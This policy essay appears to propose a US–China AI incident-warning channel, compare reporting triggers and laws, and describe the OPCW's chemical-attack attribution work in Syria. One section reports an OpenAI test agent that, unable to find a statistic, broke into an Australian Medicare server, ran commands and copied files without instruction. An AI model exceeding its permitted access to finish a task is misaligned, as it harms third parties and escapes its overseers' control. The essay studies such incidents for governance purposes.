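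A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but it makes silence harder to interpret. If Beijing has promised nothing, its silence after an incident may mean that it does not know, is still checking or would rather not tell. A promise to warn would make its silence slightly more informative, and hiding an incident would become a breach that Beijing might later have to explain. But neither government could verify such a promise, and a government that expected to break it would probably not sign.

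The two governments could instead make only the channel's operating rules binding. Each would staff its desk at all hours, acknowledge every message within a fixed time and take part in a weekly test, but sending a warning would remain voluntary. Following these rules would reveal no secrets, and each side could check whether the other was complying.

### How much it should cover

Elmgren and Koh have in mind incidents that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. These include misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, would not qualify.

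Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could build a broader crisis mechanism, with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for yet. They would begin with regular exchanges between technical experts on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The experts would compare ways of testing for these risks and reducing them. They would not discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models or pressure on China to restrict open models. The two sides might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened, which would be a simple version of the channel.

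In the "AI Risk and Incident Dialogue" that Godek and Elmgren propose, officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, establish notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The September texts provide for an exchange of views and a channel, but not for a review. A review would be the most useful addition to what the leaders announced, because officers used the reviews under the naval agreement to raise bad practices and get them changed.

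According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when a serious incident involves one of its *own* country's models. Negotiators should examine this limit, because it would exclude Ruhl's second scenario, where the model comes from a third country. It could also leave Washington sending most of the warnings, which American officials might come to resent. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, so Beijing would often know no more than anyone else about how people were using them. American companies keep their strongest models closed, hold the records of their use, and have more to lose from theft. A rule asking each side to share what it knew about any dangerous system, whoever built it, would be fairer and more useful.

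### Leaders or technical officers

Ruhl values hotlines partly because they let governments manage incidents at the highest levels. Elmgren and Koh want quick access to technically capable counterparts. So does Xiao, whose proposal from Tsinghua University calls for contact points in the relevant agencies. The Washington–Moscow experience suggests that duty officers are suited to handling most of the traffic.

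Rank is a harder problem in the dialogue that supervises the channel. In the summer of 2026, Beijing was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership group. MacCarthy and Schonander feared a repeat of Geneva, with political figures on one side and engineers on the other. Triolo thought a senior figure would help only if both sides also brought people with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and the work of the laboratories. In the end, He Lifeng led the Chinese team in September, and both he and Cai sat in on the Shenzhen summit.

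If Chinese duty officers stay silent because they lack the authority to speak, only a senior official of Cai's or He's standing, not an expert, can give it to them. At an early session of the dialogue, each delegation's leader could therefore sign a list of facts that the duty desk may release without asking anyone.

### Two countries or more

Elmgren and Koh would start with just the United States and China, because those two countries lead in advanced AI and a small membership means fewer competing agendas. Other countries could join later. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine that the bilateral talks could eventually grow into a network of specialised regulators from many countries. The network would exchange information but would not itself regulate.

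The existing groups do not bring the two powers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, did not include China among its initial members. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. That September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, to be set up after governments had agreed on some basic bans and ways to verify them.

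Starting with two countries is probably right, since a line that Washington and Beijing both answer would be hard enough to achieve. But AI incidents will often involve a third country as the victim or the host state. Australia's government waited from June to September to hear about an OpenAI agent, and a US–China line would not have helped it. The US and China could agree on when one of them may forward the other's warning. Without such a rule, a duty officer in Beijing who learned from Washington that an American agent was loose in Indonesian computers would have to choose between breaking a confidence and leaving Indonesia unwarned.

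### Why IAPS would leave attribution out

Elmgren and Koh's proposed channel would carry factual, technical information. They rule out using it for attribution or exchanging intelligence, and would send clearly hostile incidents already attributed to a state to unnamed "other mechanisms". They give no separate reason for this, but it follows from the rest of their design. They expect both governments to maintain the channel because both fear accidents, thieves and terrorists. If one side used it to accuse the other, the accused would have a reason to stop answering. There is a precedent in Beijing's departure from the cybersecurity working group after the American indictments of 2014. A government might also stop volunteering facts that its rival could use to accuse it.

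This is a sensible way to protect the line, but it leaves out what a harmed government most wants to know, which is whether the other government was responsible. Suppose an AI agent shuts down part of a Chinese power grid and investigators trace it to an American company's model. Beijing could send the account names and server addresses through the channel. Washington could reply that the account belonged to a customer in a third country and that the company had closed it. Both messages would be factual and helpful, but Beijing still would not know whether an American agency had been behind the customer.

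The rule would also be hard to apply on the first day, when nobody knows whether the incident is hostile. Officials would start using the channel, and the rule might then require them to stop once they became suspicious. The exchange of facts would end just as the risk of mistaken blame was rising. It would be better to let technical messages continue whatever either government suspects, and to forbid only accusations. A leader could use the presidential line to assure the other that the state did not order the act, and a separate body could investigate whether that was true.

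### Could the channel end up empty?

Some analysts doubt that rivals will share much about a technology they are racing to develop. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but will find it very difficult to "take aggressive action together" because both also value AI as a means of competing. Trump also stressed the competition that month, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins."

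A warning channel requires much less than aggressive joint action, since neither country has to slow down to use it. McGuire, who favours tighter limits on selling chips to China, says that even escalating those limits would not rule out cooperation on AI safety. On the Monday of the Shenzhen week in November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders met that Thursday anyway, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks. This was only a small test, and nobody yet knows whether officials would send an embarrassing warning in such a week.

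American officials may also worry that China will demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they benefit about equally. They see signs of this in Washington's reaction to Mythos and in China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Their reply is partly reasonable, but a government can value a channel and still threaten to close it if it thinks the other side values it more. The September agreement is mildly encouraging because looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, and the United States tightened them two months later. But the summit also extended a trade truce and advanced tariff cuts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI channel was part of a larger bargain.

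Mistrust could also make the channel useless if each side read the other's messages as manoeuvres. Before the September summit, commentators in Chinese state media argued that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese development. In November, on the same day that he praised the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them. Kelly and colleagues' answer is that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis. Routine messages would at least give each side a record of how often the other's statements had proved accurate.

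The most practical objection is that the governments may have nothing to send. Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report AI incidents at home, and that poor information could cause confusion between the two governments. They would start anyway, because building the channel will take time and the risks are growing quickly. That is a good argument for opening the channel early, but it will carry little information until developers are required to report incidents to their own governments. In the Australian case, a duty officer in Washington could have warned Canberra in June only if OpenAI had noticed the breach and reported it.

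## Deciding when to warn and what the warning should say

A crisis channel is useful only if someone decides that an event deserves a warning. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia heard nothing about it for 84 days. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction.

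OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of its usual safeguards. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The company's explanation, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), is that the agent had trouble finding the figure, so it looked for a way into the statistics service of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent ran commands on the server, copied internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models also collected data, some of it public, from three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies.

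The break-in happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI discovered it only because the Hugging Face incident in July led the company to review its earlier tests. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister released to parliament. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address where members of the public report security flaws.

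Australian politicians objected to the delay at least as much as to the break-in. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it told the government was unacceptable. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). An Anthropic executive told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days.

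### Where the chain broke

Before anyone can warn of an AI incident, the developer has to notice it. The warning then usually has to pass from the developer to its own government, and from there to the government of the affected country. In the Medicare case, though, OpenAI wrote directly to the foreign agency, so the US government played no visible part.

| Stage | Time taken | Cause of the delay |
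|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the break-in | Up to 55 days | It did not review old test runs until after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | At least 29 days | It wanted to finish investigating first |
| Services Australia opens the email | About 36 hours | Staff checked the inbox once a day |
| The prime minister's office hears | About 8 more days | Staff handled the email as an ordinary security flaw |

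The longest delay was the 55 days before anyone at OpenAI knew what had happened. A law requiring developers to report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought Australia's notice forward by about four weeks, but it would not have shortened those 55 days. Governments that want early warnings therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests.

The delay inside the Australian government was shorter but easier to avoid. Services Australia's staff spent several days checking that the flaw was real. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government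 arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise an event like this. Because they were unsure whether it was a new kind of event, they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

Sending the warning through Washington might have helped, since an American duty officer could have known which Australian office was staffed at 2:42 a.m. But it would also have added another office where the message could be delayed. A developer should probably tell the victim and its own government at the same time, and let the two governments compare what they received.

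### Triggers in older agreements

Governments have already agreed on what should trigger a warning about nuclear weapons, nuclear power and disease. None of the three sets of rules requires deaths in another country before a warning is given.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must be told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | The other government, immediately |
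| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident with an actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | States that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency, "forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Any case of four listed diseases, or another event that meets two of four tests | The World Health Organization (WHO), within 24 hours of the country's assessment |

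The 1971 agreement comes closest to addressing the problem of mistaken blame. It requires each side to warn the other of any incident that could start a war, whatever the cause. Each side must also give warning if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if this could create the same risk. A government may therefore have to report something it does not understand. In less clear cases, each side must act to reduce the chance of misinterpretation, and may volunteer or request information. The AI equivalent would be a duty to warn when an agent's behaviour could look like an attack, even if the sender could not yet explain the behaviour.

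Governments negotiated the 1986 convention within months of the Chernobyl disaster. Workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident. The convention covers accidents at private as well as state-run facilities, and an AI agreement would need to do the same. Sweden could measure radiation on its own soil, but a country may never notice that an agent has copied its files.

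The health regulations combine a short list with a judgement. A country must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new type of human influenza, and SARS, even if there is only one case. For other events, its officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
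- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must report an event if two of the answers are yes. The regulations also require countries to build the capacity to detect outbreaks locally, which addresses the stage where the Medicare warning was delayed most. The WHO may follow up reports from other sources and ask the country for an initial reply within 24 hours. Governments have still often been slow to report, but the rules at least make delays visible.

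### What developers must report at home

California and the European Union have made some AI incidents reportable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets detailed reporting deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in infrastructure or hiring, and a more general reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

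| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Stolen weights or loss of control, if it leads to harm such as death or injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days |
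| SB 53 | Any of these, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider becomes aware |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

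In California, developers send the 15-day reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the 24-hour reports to an appropriate authority, such as the police. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets them more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the duties on high-risk systems, so anyone relying on these deadlines will need to check which have taken effect.

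Neither law would have produced a warning to the Australian government. Nobody died or was injured in the Medicare breach, and OpenAI has not suggested that the agent deceived it, so SB 53 probably required no report. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California with no duty to inform a foreign government. The EU's rules apply to incidents in Europe.

Some proposals for stricter rules have the same gap. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that each American developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose, for example, an unacceptable cyber threat. The developer would then have to report anything that weakened a claim in the case within 24 hours of discovering it. This definition of an incident is attractive because it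 includes near misses and makes the developer decide in advance what would prove the argument wrong. But Ortega limits the scheme to models that the public can use, and the agents that entered Medicare and Hugging Face were both running in internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write such cases for internal use, which now looks essential.

The Australian review recommended that the government consider requiring reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" by set deadlines. This wording would cover the Medicare breach without requiring proof of harm. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*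 (2026), said the government would go further than the review recommended and make reporting compulsory. Legislation is due in 2027.

### Testing triggers on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria like these would pick out the incidents that governments need to hear about. They took ideas from rules on health, finance, aviation and nuclear accidents, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria. An assessor works through them in order:

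1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
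5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

"Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An event that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", whether or not anyone has been harmed. So does an event that has caused severe harm and is spreading across borders.

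| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
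| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The study's most useful finding for a government channel is that rules requiring confirmed harm miss some of the most dangerous events. When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the copying but cannot see what the thief does next, and the eventual victim may see the damage without knowing about the theft. A report due only once someone can connect the theft with an injury will usually come too late to prevent one. Losing control of a model creates the same problem. Gomez and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, SB 53's clause on deception was the only trigger in the two laws that clearly applied without confirmed harm. The EU's code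 of practice partly fills the gap for stolen weights, but only for companies that have signed it.

One proposal is to warn before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The proposal deliberately leaves out intent, because investigators can seldom establish it early and countries must report a disease outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out is the right choice for preventing mistaken blame, because a government that waited to establish intent would be silent while others were guessing.

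Their criticism of numerical thresholds is also persuasive. A cyberattack that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm would fall far below SB 53's thresholds. The EU's rules for financial firms set lower ones, such as an outage that lasts more than 24 hours or affects at least two member states, and require firms to count incidents with a common cause together. This matters for AI because one source can produce many small events. For example, users were generating about 6,700 images an hour at the peak of the Grok episode.

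Other problems the study identifies do not belong on a crisis line. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm like this has no start date, so a crisis line would carry either constant warnings about it or none. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure the normal rate of such harm and report unusual changes. A regulator could supervise this reporting better than a duty officer could.

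Gomez and colleagues chose the test incidents, applied their own criteria and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They escalated the deepfake and psychological harm cases because the combined harm was severe, although they report that neither reached level 4 in any single category. They did not run the criteria on a large batch of trivial events, so the study does not show how many false alarms a duty officer would receive.

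A channel between rival governments would also have to handle the first two criteria differently. A reasonable suspicion that AI was involved should be enough, because it may not be possible to confirm this on the first day. The channel should also cover military systems, since excluding them would leave out the incidents most likely to start a war.

### Triggers for an AI channel

The health regulations offer the best pattern, because a duty officer can apply a short list at night without asking for a ruling. Governments could agree always to send a warning when:

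- an AI agent has entered a system in the other country and its developer or operator did not intend it to
- someone has stolen the weights of one of the most capable models
- nobody can promptly stop a system that is able to cause serious harm
- an AI-enabled military system has malfunctioned where the other side's forces could notice.

For anything else, the officer could ask four questions and send a warning if the answer to at least two was yes. The first three, close to those in the health regulations, would be whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, and whether it could spread across a border. The fourth, in the spirit of the 1971 agreement, would be whether the other government could mistake the event for a deliberate act.

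The Medicare breach would have qualified under the first item on the list as soon as OpenAI found it. Governments would probably resist the second item, because having a model stolen is embarrassing and a warning might help a rival find the thief first. They could start by warning of thefts by criminals and other non-state groups, which the US and Chinese governments both say they fear.

### A model message

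OpenAI's email described the flaw fairly and offered a briefing, but it contained a serious mistake. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Its public statement eighteen days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team that relied on the email might have left those credentials unchanged.

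A fixed form, like the notices that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange, would make such mistakes easier to avoid. The 1986 convention lists what a nuclear notice should contain, including the time and place, the "assumed or established" cause, the likely development and the protective measures taken. The form below adapts the idea, and its entries show what Washington might have sent Canberra in mid-August.

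| Field | What the sender enters | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type and reference | Break-in, theft, malfunction or undetermined; first report, update or correction | First report of a break-in by an AI agent |
| What is known | Times in UTC, systems, accounts and server addresses, with the source of each fact | OpenAI reports that a test agent ran commands on the Medicare statistics server on 18 June |
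| What is not known | Open questions that could change the recipient's response | Whether the agent took credentials or entered other systems |
| Whether the system has been stopped | Stopped, still running or unknown, and how the sender checked | The test has ended; OpenAI is looking for anything the agent left behind |
| What the recipient can do | Steps that are safe to take before the facts are complete | Save the server's logs, change all credentials on it and close the flaw |
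| Who to call | A duty officer and an engineer, on numbers that someone answers at all hours | Two names and numbers |
| Next message | A time, whether or not there is news | Within 24 hours |

A warning should state its type first because the type determines who reads the rest. OpenAI's message arrived in an inbox for vulnerabilities, labelled as a vulnerability, and staff treated it as one. Times should be in UTC, the standard reference time, because the same event fell on 18 June in one country and 19 June in the other.

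A first report should always fill in the field for unknowns. An investigator who has not looked for stolen credentials should say so, because "no evidence" can mean either that a thorough search found nothing or that nobody searched. Naming the source of each fact also protects the sending government if the developer's account turns out to be wrong.

The form has no space for a statement that the government did not order the act, because that assurance should come from a leader.

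### The costs of sending a warning

Officials will hesitate to send even a well-written warning because of what it could reveal. A warning that an agent has broken into a well-defended network shows a rival that the sender's country has a model that can do this. A list of server addresses may reveal how closely a government watches its companies, and a description of a flaw is useful to anyone who wants to exploit it before the recipient fixes it. Sending the technical details separately, to a named engineer, would reduce this last risk.

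Sending a warning also invites blame. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its ability to detect variants quickly. Officials elsewhere could easily have concluded that it was wiser to wait before reporting a new variant.

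The Medicare case suggests the opposite, since most of the criticism concerned OpenAI's slowness. But it shows only what happens to a sender who warns late, and nobody can compare it with incidents that developers found and never disclosed. Governments could make honest warnings less risky for the sender by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility and that the recipient will not publish it without notice. California similarly exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

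Developers may begin to report everything once they face penalties for silence. When serious events are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's developers notice 1,000 odd events a year, of which five are serious enough to concern another government. A trigger that catches all five but also flags 5 percent of the others would produce about 55 warnings, of which one in eleven would be serious. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would reduce the total to about 15 warnings, of which one in three would be serious.

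The recipient's staff would learn that most messages can wait. Services Australia's daily check was a reasonable way to handle tips from the public, but it delayed the one message that needed attention at once. Raising the threshold for sending a message would reduce the volume but also lose early warnings. It would be better to mark each message as urgent or for information, as Gomez and colleagues do with "escalate" and "alert", and to require immediate acknowledgement only for the urgent ones. The two sides could then check every few months how many of the messages marked urgent had been urgent.

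### Finding someone to receive it

A sender also needs up-to-date contact details. A UN working group on the security of information technology agreed in 2023 to set up a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government can name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Joining is voluntary, and more than a hundred states had done so by mid-2025.

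UN staff send the contacts a test message about twice a year and ask them to reply, which helps show which officials have changed jobs. They also drew up an optional template in which a government briefly describes the incident and the help it wants, and the recipient acknowledges the request and says when it can answer. The template is less suitable for a government that needs to admit that a system from its own country caused the trouble than for one that needs help, because it was not designed to convey whether the system is still running or what the sender does not yet know.

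The directory could still save governments the work of negotiating a new institution. They could add an AI contact to each entry and attach a form like the one above. The tests would have to become harder. One could be an unannounced message at three in the morning that the contact has to pass to an engineer.

The directory is for governments, so OpenAI could not have used it to find the right office in Canberra. A developer in that position needs one phone number in its own country that it can call at any hour, answered by someone who can look up the foreign contact and forward the warning.

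## Establishing who did it: the chemical-weapons Investigation and Identification Team

A warning contains only what its sender knows and is willing to admit. When one government accuses another of an attack and the other denies it, a third party has to find out who was responsible. The most thorough attempt so far is the investigation of chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and has 193 member states. Its Investigation and Identification Team has named those responsible for seven attacks, but even its fastest report took three years to appear.

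### From fact-finding to attribution

Syria joined the Convention in the autumn of 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It then surrendered the chemical stockpile it had declared. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate them. The mission could determine whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but it had no authority to identify the attacker.

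The UN Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 with the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State for two. It could also work fairly quickly, naming the Syrian government less than seven months after sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. But the mechanism needed approval to continue from the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, has a veto. Russia vetoed the renewal two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, and twice more in November. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks* traces the creation of the OPCW's own team to that deadlock.

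No member has a veto in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where each has one vote. Britain requested a special session after the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. On 27 June members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the two-thirds majority that the Convention requires. The new team could take up any case in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint mechanism had not reached a conclusion. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the team continued the mechanism's work under the OPCW's sole authority.

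Russia, Syria, Iran and others voted against. They argued that the Convention gives the OPCW a technical role and no power to assign guilt, and that members would have to amend the Convention to add that power. They also argued that only the Security Council may decide who is responsible for a threat to peace.

The team set out its legal basis in its first report, published in April 2020 (OPCW 2020). Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Conference reviews compliance and may decide on any matter related to the treaty, and the staff must carry out the functions it gives them. An annex already required inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The annex is probably the supporters' best argument, although finding where a weapon came from differs from finding who used it. The team read its mandate broadly, to include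 anyone who organised or sponsored an attack.

This legal case seems good enough, but even after the vote, Syria and some other members refused to recognise or help the team. In November 2018 opponents also voted against the budget that would pay for it, and lost by 99 to 27.

### How the team works

The team began work in June 2019. By then, the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents, and the joint mechanism had identified who was responsible for six of them. The team chose nine of the other 33 based on the number of casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the chemical involved. It started with three attacks in one week of March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town held by armed opposition groups.

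Before weighing the evidence, the investigators wrote down how the events might have happened:

- Someone prepared a chemical weapon elsewhere, brought it to the site and used it there.
- An aircraft dropped a chemical weapon.
- Someone fired or released a chemical weapon in another way, for example from the ground.
- No chemical attack took place, and someone spread chemicals at the site of a conventional explosion to incriminate one side.

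For each possibility, the investigators also asked whether commanders had organised the operation or a rogue unit had acted alone. They then gathered evidence on the military situation, the weather, the munition and its impact, aircraft movements, victims' symptoms, weapon fragments and chemical samples.

The team cannot summon witnesses or seize documents. In its Ltamenah investigation, it interviewed 20 people, drew on earlier statements and received help from 16 governments. After each interview, translators used a full transcript to catch any mistakes by the interpreter. The investigators kept their files on computers not connected to outside networks.

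Once a sample reaches the OPCW, staff record every transfer. The OPCW's own laboratory checks the seals, divides the sample and sends portions to two outside laboratories. It also sends control samples, some with the chemical in question and some without, to check that each laboratory can tell them apart. Establishing what happened to an object before the OPCW received it is much harder. The team reconstructs that period from documents, interviews and videos that specialists have confirmed were filmed where claimed.

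Investigators state a finding when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" it. The team defines this as having enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that someone was involved, and does not put a percentage on it. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a similar test when they issue an arrest warrant, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

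In remarks on the Ltamenah report, the team's coordinator described its task as making findings of fact, not law (OPCW (2020)). The coordinator later said, in remarks on another attack, that only the OPCW's member states can decide that a country has broken the Convention, and only courts can convict people (OPCW (2023)).

The investigators also decided to draw no conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate. This was sensible and fair, since a government might keep inspectors out for many reasons besides hiding a chemical attack.

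### Ltamenah, March 2017

In March 2017 armed groups advanced to within five kilometres of government-held Hama, close enough to fire rockets at its airbase. Ltamenah was one of their supply centres, so the government had a military reason to attack it. The investigators noted that the armed groups also had a possible motive, because a staged attack would turn opinion against the government.

The team concluded that a Syrian Su-22 jet dropped a sarin bomb south of the town at about 6 a.m. on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people. A second Su-22 attack with sarin, at about the same hour on 30 March, affected at least 60. On the afternoon of 25 March, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of an underground hospital. A surgeon who was operating at the time died a few hours later.

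Much of the evidence about the sarin attacks would also have fitted a hoax.

| Evidence | What the team found | Could it fit a staged attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Light winds, and cool air trapped near the ground, which suit sarin | Yes, if the organisers had chosen the morning carefully |
| Craters | Smaller than an ordinary bomb of that size would leave | Yes, with the right amount of explosive |
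| Symptoms | Pinpoint pupils, breathing trouble and heavy saliva | Yes, if they had real sarin |
| Flights | A Syrian Su-22 attacked Ltamenah at about the right time on both days | Only if they timed the hoax to match a real flight |
| Fragments | Parts of an M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria made | Only if they had such a bomb or its remains |
| Chemical markers | Sarin that matched Syria's production method | Only if they had Syrian sarin or its ingredients |

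The flight evidence came partly from a network of spotters who watched aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people of air raids. According to other sources, a jet left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 on 30 March and returned at 6:03. The OPCW report does not identify all of these sources, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable they are.

The team was strict about the chain of custody for the fragments. In February 2018, almost eleven months after the first sarin attack, the Fact-Finding Mission received pieces of metal from the crater. The team thought two of the six pieces it examined might have come from a chemical weapon. It set one aside because its origin was uncertain and nobody could fully account for where it had been. The other was part of a bomb's nose. The team traced its history through videos and witness interviews, and specialists then compared its shape with drawings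 of Syrian bombs.

The chemical comparison was possible because the OPCW had samples from the stockpile that Syria had surrendered. Syria made binary sarin, so its technicians mixed the final ingredients in the bomb shortly before use. One of these ingredients, methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), contains impurities that depend on how it was made. Three laboratories analysed DF from the Syrian stockpile, and one of them used it to make sarin. The by-products closely matched the chemicals in samples from Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The full analysis is in a classified annex that only member states can read.

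### How the team tested for a hoax

The team tested whether a hoaxer had put real sarin on the remains of an ordinary bomb. For the team, specialists opened two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle from the bomb of 30 March. All three were very difficult to open, and the plugs were still intact. Laboratories found traces of the same kind of binary sarin inside. The paddle also contained a type of grease that would have helped it turn. A hoaxer would have had to get the chemicals into closed metal parts and think of adding the lubricant.

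Munitions specialists considered three ways someone could instead have blown up an empty M4000 bomb on the ground and spread sarin around it afterwards, and thought none of them realistic. The fuze showed signs of having worked normally on impact, and an extra explosive charge would have damaged it differently.

Armed groups might also have captured a chemical bomb or sarin from the government. But Damascus had always insisted that its stockpile was under full control, and that it had destroyed or used all its M4000s by November 2013. The team found no information contradicting the claim of full control.

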